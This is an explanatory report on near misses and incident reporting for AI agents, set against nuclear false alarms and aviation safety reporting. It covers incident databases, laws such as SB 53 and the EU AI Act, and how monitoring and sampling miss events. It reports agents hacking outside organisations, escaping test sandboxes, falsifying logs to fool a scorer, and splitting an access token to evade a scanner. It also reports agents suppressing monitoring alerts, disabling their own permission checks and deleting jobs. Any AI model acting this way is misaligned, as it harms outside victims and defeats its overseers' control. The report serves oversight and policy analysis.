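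One account of these alarms comes from Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, retold it in his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996). A military aide telephoned Brzezinski at three in the morning to report that the Soviet Union had launched 220 missiles, then called back to say it was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead soon. He was about to call the president when the aide phoned a third time and said that other warning systems showed no launches.

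Gates blamed the alarm on exercise tapes loaded by mistake. That resembles the failure of November 1979, but that alarm came at 10:50 a.m. in Washington. The hour and the string of twos fit the June 1980 alarm, which a faulty chip caused, and Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013) dates the call to that night. The story records what Brzezinski heard, feared and was about to do, but attributes the alarm to the wrong malfunction.

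The files have sometimes made events look worse. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used declassified military records to reconstruct a false alarm on October 28, 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis. Radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to strike near Tampa, Florida. When no explosion came, they found that a test tape simulating such an attack had been running just as a satellite came over the horizon. Test data also caused a better-known false warning in 1979. Sagan argues that military organisations had learned too little from such events, partly because their members had reasons to hide failures or to present them as proof that the safeguards worked.

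Other records have made a close call look less dangerous. A secret review for the US president in 1990 concluded that Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, may have put relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger". In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles used some of the Eastern bloc's own documents from the time to argue that Soviet leaders did not believe the exercise was cover for an attack. The American reviewers had inferred Soviet fears largely from intelligence.

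### Petrov and the dispute over closeness

Most of what is known about the Soviet false alarm of September 26, 1983, still comes from witnesses. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

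Petrov's reasons are the strongest part of the account. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. No technical log could have recorded this reasoning, and the written log was incomplete. Petrov later said his superiors reprimanded him for not filling it in during the alarm, when he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other.

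Petrov's account is much weaker evidence of how close the world came to nuclear war. Thirty years later, he told the BBC that the odds of the warning being real had been 50-50. For war to follow, Petrov would have had to report an attack, his superiors would have had to believe it, and Soviet leaders would have had to launch before ground radars could confirm any missiles. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, has argued that a satellite warning alone would not have been enough for a launch. But the alarm came less than four weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, when relations with Washington were very bad. Without the Soviet files, outsiders can't say how much that would have affected the leaders' judgement.

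*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London institute Chatham House, reviews 13 cases in which countries came close to using nuclear weapons. It concludes that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by departing from procedure, and that the risk is higher than governments assume. In *On the Brink—Really?* (2017), Bruno Tertrais examines 37 alleged crises and technical incidents and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He credits human prudence and effective controls for the absence of nuclear use since 1945, and regards the idea of a permanently high risk as a myth.

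They agree on many of the facts, and differ mainly over whether having a sensible person on duty counts as luck or as part of the system. The answer depends on whether a different officer would have done the same. Petrov believed his colleagues would not have, because they were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, while he had a civilian education. His testimony about them is useful, but what they would have done remains his guess. If prudence stopped every known alarm, as Tertrais argues, that is good evidence that most officers are prudent, but it doesn't show how the least prudent one would have behaved. The known alarms also may not be representative, given Sagan's point about concealment.

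In the ship case, an inspector general could ask the officials who took a second look what made them suspicious, who had the authority to stop the operation, and whether anyone resisted. People can answer such questions well if asked soon. The analyst's memory of the chatbot's answer would be much less reliable, especially after months of hearing that the answer was false. Only a saved copy could show whether the chatbot had presented its claim about the cargo as fact or as a possibility.

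## What incident databases and required reports capture

The ship report became public because four people talked to CNN, and the Hugging Face intrusion became public because both companies disclosed it. Public databases of AI incidents consist mostly of events that surfaced in these ways. Some governments now also require AI companies to report certain events, but most of these requirements apply only after serious harm, so they leave out nearly every near miss.

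### How the databases collect entries

Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database, and its editors decide whether the report describes a new incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that a public leaderboard of submitters encourages people to send more. On September 21, 2026, the highest-numbered incident on the database's front page was 1697. The number is an identifier, so it only roughly indicates the database's size.

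The OECD's monitor finds events by using software to search news coverage, group articles about the same event and label each event an incident or a hazard. The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository also takes submissions from the public. It defines an incident as an event that "becomes public" and causes or could cause harm, which excludes events that companies keep private. The AI Incident Tracker at MIT sorts entries from the AI Incident Database by type of risk and harm, so a rise in both the tracker and the database is only one piece of evidence.

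None of the four gives a total for near misses. The AI Incident Database mixes them with actual harms, the OECD mixes them with other hazards, and AIAAIC uses one definition for both actual and potential harm. The AI Incident Database hosts a classification scheme from CSET that separates harms that have occurred from those that may yet occur, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of the database's schemes to the whole collection.

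### Why they miss events that a barrier stopped

The top five entries on the AI Incident Database's front page that September all had a victim. Two police officers had tracked women with licence-plate readers, a medical AI tool had added false drug use to a patient's record, a man had allegedly made sexual deepfakes of a former neighbour, and an attacker had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan the stabbing of three children. Four of the reports came from news outlets and the fifth from a prosecutor's press release. A month's new entries can describe earlier events. One of the news stories dated from October 2022, and another covered the trial for an attack in October 2024.

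A near miss usually has no victim to complain and no trial for reporters to cover. If a monitor stops an agent from deleting a hospital's files, the only people who know may be the staff who received the alert, and their employer has little reason to publicise it. As a result, organisations with more effective barriers contribute less to the databases.

Even events that affect outsiders can stay hidden for months, so early counts of incidents can miss them. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language website, used it as a message board, and also targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. The public learned of the website in early September, when Reuters linked it to OpenAI, as Mission Local recounts. Independent security researchers revealed the RubyGems episode a week later, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said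 its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw.

Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI had sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations by September 30. The company sent them where its models had bypassed someone's security controls, may have disrupted an online service, or had otherwise affected outside websites or services. OpenAI would not have sent a notice about an attempt that its own barriers stopped, so the notices leave out the clearest near misses.

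A company's silence is weak evidence that nothing happened. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed models escaping their test environments, but cautioned that other developers might have had similar incidents. By early September, Meta had disclosed unauthorised access by its systems.

### Why the counts cannot give rates

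Calculating a rate requires the number of events and the number of opportunities for one to occur. The databases contain an unknown share of the events and no count of the opportunities, such as the number of agent runs.

Suppose a database lists 20 break-ins by agents in one year and 40 in the next, and that companies ran five times as many agents in the second year. If the same share of break-ins reached the press in both years, the risk per run fell by 60%. If that share fell to a quarter of its earlier level, the true number of break-ins rose eightfold and the risk per run rose by 60%. The database would contain the same entries in both cases.

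It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the Hugging Face intrusion, *Incident 1604*, although about 700 agents took part. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure, or one model harming people in many separate deployments, is one incident or many.

### How aviation gets people to report near misses

In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly cleared a ridge. United warned its own pilots about the near miss, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later, on December 1, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing all 92 people on board.

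The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) with FAA funding. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and dispatchers can all send reports. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details before adding a report to the public database, and return the part of the form that identifies the sender.

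The sender also gets some legal protection. FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, provided the violation was unintentional and the pilot had no other in the previous five years. This gives pilots a personal reason to report. ASRS received roughly 100,000 reports a year before the pandemic and has collected more than two million in all.

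The two million reports in NASA's aviation database don show how often each kind of mistake happens. NASA warns users that the reports are voluntary and not a random sample, so many reports of one kind of mistake may only mean that pilots are more willing to report it, or more afraid that the FAA already knows about it. The system is most useful for finding hazards that nobody was looking for.

Aviation has mandatory as well as voluntary reporting. Aircraft operators in the United States must notify the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, of certain events, including some in which nobody is hurt. For example, they must report when the crew of a plane flying on instruments had to obey a collision-avoidance alert to avert a substantial risk of collision, even though the alert worked and no harm resulted.

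### Proposals for AI and the objections to them

Shrishak proposes confidential reporting for AI, as in the aviation system. Dixon and Frase would go further and require companies to report near misses as well as harms, using a standard form. The form would cover the type of event, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. Others who favour wide reporting argue that some harms look trivial individually and become serious only in aggregate.

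The best argument for mandatory reporting is that, under a voluntary system, companies that volunteer information get more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) makes this point and proposes requiring reports of events that are unexpected, show advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or reveal a failure of safety or security, whether or not anyone was harmed.

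*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, argues that compulsory reports should be for clearly defined serious events and that voluntary channels are generally better suited to near misses. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from attackers and dangerous capabilities. A company whose own test environment had failed might struggle to decide which of these three categories applied. The brief credits the arrangement with concrete safety improvements but does not say how many near misses members have shared. So far, the information goes only to other members.

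The members have an obvious interest in keeping compulsory reporting narrow, but their objections need answers.

The Forum warns that broad definitions would produce so many reports that regulators could miss the serious ones. The problem is worse for AI agents than for aviation, since a monitor may flag more events in a day than a pilot sees in a career. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent events, which companies could combine and anonymise. A company could report the number of near misses of each kind every quarter and describe only a few in full. If it also had to state how many agent runs it had monitored, regulators could calculate the rate of reported near misses per run, which they can't do with databases built from press coverage.

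Companies will withhold information if a report can be used as evidence against them. To reassure them, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This protects companies less than the FAA's rule, which limits how the regulator may use a report.

The Forum says companies share less when they fear losing ground to competitors. Removing names from reports works in aviation because thousands of crews fly the same types of aircraft. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a report about an unreleased model in a hacking test would identify its developer to anyone in the industry. Regulators would probably have to keep the details confidential and publish only summaries.

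Most of these proposals also put the duty to report on companies, whereas ASRS depends on individuals. An engineer at an AI company who wants to report a near miss has more to fear from their employer than from a regulator. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators, Duball writes, citing The Wall Street Journal. One of the three said they had been the contact for METR and Redwood Research during the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. A version of ASRS that protected people only from the government would do little for employees who fear dismissal.

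### What the law requires companies to report

The main laws on reporting AI incidents are in the European Union and a few American states. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's SB 53 into practice, explains that the law is meant to generate evidence about risks that lawmakers do not yet understand well.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
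|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk AI systems) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | The 2024 Act set a start date of August 2, 2026, but the Commission later proposed delaying the high-risk rules |
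| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice (the most capable general-purpose models) | The same harms; the code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | In force; the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Three kinds of event that involve actual harm, or a model's deception of its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 1, 2026 |
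| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same as in California | 72 hours | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, with the same definition of a reportable event as California and New York.

Nearly all these triggers require harm. In California, a developer must report theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), tampering with them, or loss of control over a model only if it results in death or injury. The third trigger is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than a billion dollars in damage. Arnold and Llerena object that the government would learn little new from a report on such an event.

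The exception is the fourth trigger, which applies when a model uses deception against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Suppose an agent doing routine programming at an AI company falsifies its log so that a monitor won't detect it copying the model's weights, and an engineer catches it before the copy leaves the company. The company may well have to report this even though nobody was hurt.

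The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered many near misses. It included events such as a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law uses California's narrower definition instead.

OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice, which is voluntary. The term "near misses" appears three times in the code and nowhere in the AI Act, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks. If near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, signatories must reassess their safety framework and update their report on the model. They have no deadline for reporting near misses, but they send their model reports to the EU's AI Office, which enforces these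 rules, so a near miss could reach the regulator that way.

### Whether California's law covered the Hugging Face intrusion

Three of California's four triggers clearly did not apply, because the intrusion injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

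The deception clause makes this less clear than Snow's answer suggests. The evidence on the first of its three parts has changed. When Arnold and Llerena examined it in July, the public record did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Wijk and colleagues revealed the falsified transcripts only on August 26, more than two weeks after the hearing. Forging entries to fool a scorer the agents expected looks like deception aimed at a developer's monitoring, but the scorer did not exist and the investigators found no attempt to fool people.

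Commentators disagree about the second part. KQED read the law as excluding the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exclusion probably does not apply, because the test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception of OpenAI. Their reading is closer to the statute's wording, which excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior".

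The third part, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena consider the event a long way from mass injury or damage. Anyone who shares Cotra's view that it was a major warning shot would disagree, and the statute gives no method for measuring the increase. A company that wanted to avoid reporting the event could defend that choice on this part alone.

The clause therefore requires a company to work out what happened, and what it means for future risk, before it knows whether it has to report, even though a report is supposed to prompt that inquiry. When Mission Local asked about the case in September, after the transcript findings were public, the Office of Emergency Services replied that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

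A later discovery seems to fit the clause better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If agents did this during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. The public might not know whether OpenAI had reported it to the state, because reports under SB 53 are confidential. The state is due to begin publishing anonymised annual summaries in 2027.

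New York's amended law and the Illinois law use the same definition, so they would lead to the same uncertain result. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

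### Whether EU rules reach an unreleased model

Article 73 almost certainly did not apply to the intrusion. It covers high-risk systems, such as AI used in medical devices or to screen job applicants, and an experimental model in a hacking test is not one of them.

Whether Article 55 applies is less clear because most of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased research model. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis in Chinese, traces the difficulty to the Act's definitions. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market from its definition of general-purpose AI models, and it defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. A company that never offers a model to anyone therefore arguably has no duty under Article 55 to report what that model does, however dangerous it is. Constantin (2026), in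 *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, raised the same doubt on the day OpenAI's technical report came out.

Nearly all the other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, so the AI Office has a much firmer basis for applying the Act. OpenAI could still argue that the version in the test, with some safeguards off, was not the product it had placed on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If every agent in the July attack had run on the research model, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker, although Hugging Face would have suffered the same damage.

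The harm may also not have been serious enough to require a report. Nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed, so under the Act the case would depend on whether the break-in and the theft of private code count as serious harm to property. The code of practice's category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits better. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, so under that category its first report was due by about July 25.

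### What regulators have received

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, according to Euractiv. Neither the company nor the European Commission has published the report, so outsiders cannot compare it with OpenAI's public account. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, and Euractiv says the company filed none on the German website either. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report serious incidents fairly narrowly.

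Hennis writes instead that OpenAI filed a report about the German website, but this is probably a mix-up. Hennis quotes a Commission spokesperson's warning that reporting is "not just a tick-box". Euractiv also covered that warning, and it cites that story as its source for saying that OpenAI had not reported the website. The filing that the Commission confirmed was most likely the one about Hugging Face.

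The EU AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The request to Anthropic followed a case in which one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts dispute whether the EU AI Act covers either company's case.

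Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary, even in a compulsory report. A report with only those details would not show how the agents got out, what instructions they had or how long the company took to notice. The reporting templates that Sidhu and colleagues compare, from the European Commission, the OECD and CSET, cover timing, the systems involved, causes and impact in more detail. The elements they describe do not include how likely the event was to have ended in something worse.

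California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has had to use other powers to get details. He opened an investigation, served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October and sued the company on November 16. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company". According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders about selected security incidents. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed technical and independent reports.

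## How monitoring finds near misses, and how many it misses

A company can report only events that someone has noticed, and the only record of a near miss may be a single unread transcript among millions.

### How an event comes to notice

AI companies monitor their models in layers, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. Classifiers, programs that sort text into acceptable and suspicious, check the model's inputs and outputs during use. Slower classifiers then check the flagged text more closely. Other monitors periodically search stored logs for failures that a quick check can't detect.

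Checking actions one at a time can miss problems that appear only across a series of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked a command because it contained an access token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the command ran. OpenAI then added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. Fortune (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face intrusion, the company also introduced tools that alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pause it automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time.

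Reviewing stored transcripts can uncover events that nobody noticed at the time. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests for similar cases. Within a day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff had found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest dated from April. The tests should have been offline, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

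In one of these incidents, the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. Although this outside barrier worked, Anthropic learned of the event only when it read its own transcripts, at most months later.

Infrastructure alarms monitor computers and networks instead of the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a serious case this way on July 28, 2026. Its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that an agent had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press for its approval. The alarm, part of general security monitoring, went off because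 the agent had used Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, where the project is hosted. The activity had begun three days earlier and might have lasted longer if the agent had used an ordinary connection.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed informal monitoring by staff during everyday work and reports from outside users alongside its automated checks. One event in the company's next risk report was discovered only because of the damage it caused. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started further agents with their permission checks off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes this agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the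 deletion had failed, probably nobody would have known about these agents.

### How often people notice first

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of thousands of Microsoft incident tickets linked to generative AI services, such as Azure OpenAI, with an equal number from other cloud services. The tickets dated from June 2020 to February 2024. People such as engineers and customers, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents and 13.7% of the others.

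The monitors were also less accurate on AI services, where 11.0% of the incidents they reported were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for other services. Chen and colleagues point out that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of the monitors were adapted from tools built for other purposes. Such a tool can still register a service as healthy when its model gives bad answers, so users often have to report the problem.

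The 38.3% is a poor guide to near misses involving agents, because the incidents studied were mostly ordinary service faults. In a smaller set of severe incidents that the researchers read closely, about half were slow or degraded service, 36% were failed deployments, and 3.8% were malfunctioning content filters, the closest category to a safety failure. Customers complain about slow service, but few near misses affect them, so people may report a smaller share of near misses and more may go unnoticed. The study also excludes incidents that never got a ticket.

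### Why most alerts are false

Near misses are rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company runs agents 10 million times a day and 10 of those runs are near misses. If its monitor catches 90% of the near misses and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other runs, staff get 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones each day. At ten minutes per alert, reading them all would take more than 200 people working full time.

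The usual remedy is to review the flagged runs again, more carefully. Suppose a slower, more expensive model rereads them, keeps 90% of the true alerts and dismisses 99% of the false ones.

| Invented example, one day | Near misses | Other runs | Share that are near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 9,999,990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 9 | about 10,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
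| Still flagged after the second review | about 8 | about 100 | about 1 in 13 |

Two or three people could now read every remaining alert, but the company finds about eight of the ten near misses instead of nine.

Real reviews may do worse, because the same thing can fool both stages. Anthropic later tested newer monitors on the transcripts of its break-ins. Those that relied on the chain of thought missed the PyPI case because they accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. A second monitor reading the same text could easily make the same mistake, whereas an alarm on network traffic would not depend on the model's reasoning.

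People also dismiss correct alerts as false positives. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), human reviewers sometimes did this with warnings about flawed training environments, so those environments stayed in use for longer than they should have. Those warnings were about training tasks, but reviewers who see a dozen false alerts for every real one are also tempted to dismiss the real ones.

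The invented company checks every run, but real companies often don't. According to ai.rud.is, one of Anthropic's internal monitors in August checked 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents but only 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools. Staff read about 50 flagged runs a week. If the invented company checked a random 0.2% of its runs, its monitor would catch one near miss about every eight weeks, out of the more than 500 that would occur in that time.

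Sampling a single call also covers earlier steps of the run, because the call's input usually repeats them. Roughly half of the text from Anthropic's coding agents reached this monitor at some point. The company has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents. It admits that its earlier work had overlooked tests, where it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

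### Estimating what nobody noticed

Reviewers can estimate what a monitor misses by reading a random sample of the runs it did not flag. This works well for common misbehaviour but badly for rare events. If reviewers read *n* random runs and find no near miss, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Suppose the invented company's staff read 10,000 unflagged runs from one day and found nothing. They could conclude only that the monitor had missed fewer than about 3,000 near misses that day, when it had missed one. To lower that limit to 10, they would have to read 3 million runs.

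Staff can learn more from the same effort by sampling heavily where near misses are more likely, such as in runs on sensitive systems or runs that the monitor almost flagged. But sampling transcripts can't find near misses in runs that nobody recorded, such as those of the agents that deleted the jobs.

Another way to test a search is to see whether it finds cases the company already knows about. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs but left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. A more accurate classifier would not have caught it, because the first review never covered those transcripts.

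Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that had signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts in the second stage. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

That result is reassuring about break-ins over the internet, but four cases are a small test. A search that finds only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four incidents looked like when it designed the search. The first stage would have missed any event that left no sign of internet access.

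A third method compares two detectors. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake: they catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch carries the mark. Suppose a monitor finds 40 near misses in a year and staff report 25, including 10 that the monitor also found. The monitor caught 10 of the 25 that staff noticed, or 40%. If it catches 40% of all near misses, the total is

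40 × 25 / 10 = 100.

Together the two detectors found 55 near misses, so about 45 went unnoticed. The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. If the detectors had shared 13 cases, the estimated total would be 77, and with 7 it would be 143.

The method, called capture-recapture, assumes that the two detectors are independent. They usually aren't, because some events are easier for everyone to notice. Suppose that 50 of the 100 near misses are easy to notice and 50 are hard. The monitor finds 36 of the easy ones and 4 of the hard ones. Staff find 25 of the easy ones, including 18 that the monitor also found, and none of the hard ones. The totals are still 40 and 25, but the overlap is now 18, so the formula estimates that there were 56 near misses. The company would conclude that about 9 had gone unnoticed, when the true number was 53.

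OpenAI has published a real comparison of this kind. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, its monitor for internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not reported. A cautious reading is that the monitor catches the sort of misbehaviour an employee would notice, although applying the formula to a complete overlap gives an estimate of zero misses. A second detector that uses different evidence, such as network logs, would give a better estimate of how much other misbehaviour the monitor misses.

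### What developers and evaluators have found

In May 2026, METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and non-public information. The report concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

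The cases behind this assessment are in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Of these, 18 come from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and 2 from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's documents and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. This difference mainly reflects how much each company publishes. Like the public databases, the catalogue doesn't give the number of runs, so it can't be used to calculate how often such incidents occur.

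No agent in the 44 incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, and METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught them all. That may be true of these incidents, but one in which an agent erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or did not report.

AISI reports that it ran one hacking challenge 122 times across seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The attempt to plant malicious code in a project was a near miss in the strict sense, because a human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI found no resulting harm, but says the margin was narrow in several cases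 and depended on human vigilance.

Nine runs out of 43 is a high rate, but it is not a reliable estimate for other settings. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. The runs also influenced one another, because one agent left accounts and files online that later agents found and used.

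The published counts look very different depending on what the searchers counted as a run.

| Source | What it covers | What turned up | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 122 runs of a hacking test | 10 runs with unsanctioned actions | 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic, first review | 141,006 runs of hacking tests | 6 runs with break-ins | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic, wider search | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | 7 runs with break-ins | 1 in 69 million |
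| SecurityBrief New Zealand, on OpenAI | Tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months | About 1,000 moderate alerts, none at the highest level | At most 1 in 10,000 |

Anthropic's second search included one more run with a break-in than its first, but the break-in rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000 because the company had added hundreds of millions of transcripts, many from work in which a break-in was never likely. The useful denominator for judging the danger of such tests is the number of runs in which an agent had a hacking task and a working internet connection.

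OpenAI's figure comes from ordinary internal work, which makes it more relevant to everyday use. But it counts alerts, many of which came from staff deliberately testing the monitor. It also covers only coding work, not the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation for its Mythos Preview model, gives the company's published rates as under 0.01% of completions (single outputs) for attempts to get round restrictions and under 0.0002% for clearly dishonest behaviour. A long run contains many completions, so the share of runs affected could be higher. If a typical run had 100 completions, a rate just under 0.01% per completion could mean that nearly 1% of runs contained an attempt to get round a restriction.

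Some of the most informative results are published without the total number of cases, so a miss rate can't be calculated from them. OpenAI tested its whole-run monitor by repeating a small set of internal tasks in which the long-running model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of the missed cases was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. This was a near miss by luck, at least for any other work on that machine, because the command timed out before it ran and no safeguard had intervened.

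Evidence from public use is thinner. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a report that found 698 incidents in public transcripts and a fivefold rise in six months. As with the incident databases, wider use or more reporting could explain the rise.

From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors who rated Claude's answers used it without the filters that block help with biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is. They had about 133 million exchanges with it. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged, so Anthropic had to search the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate tests, a classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in any of them.

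## What records an investigation needs and when they can be trusted

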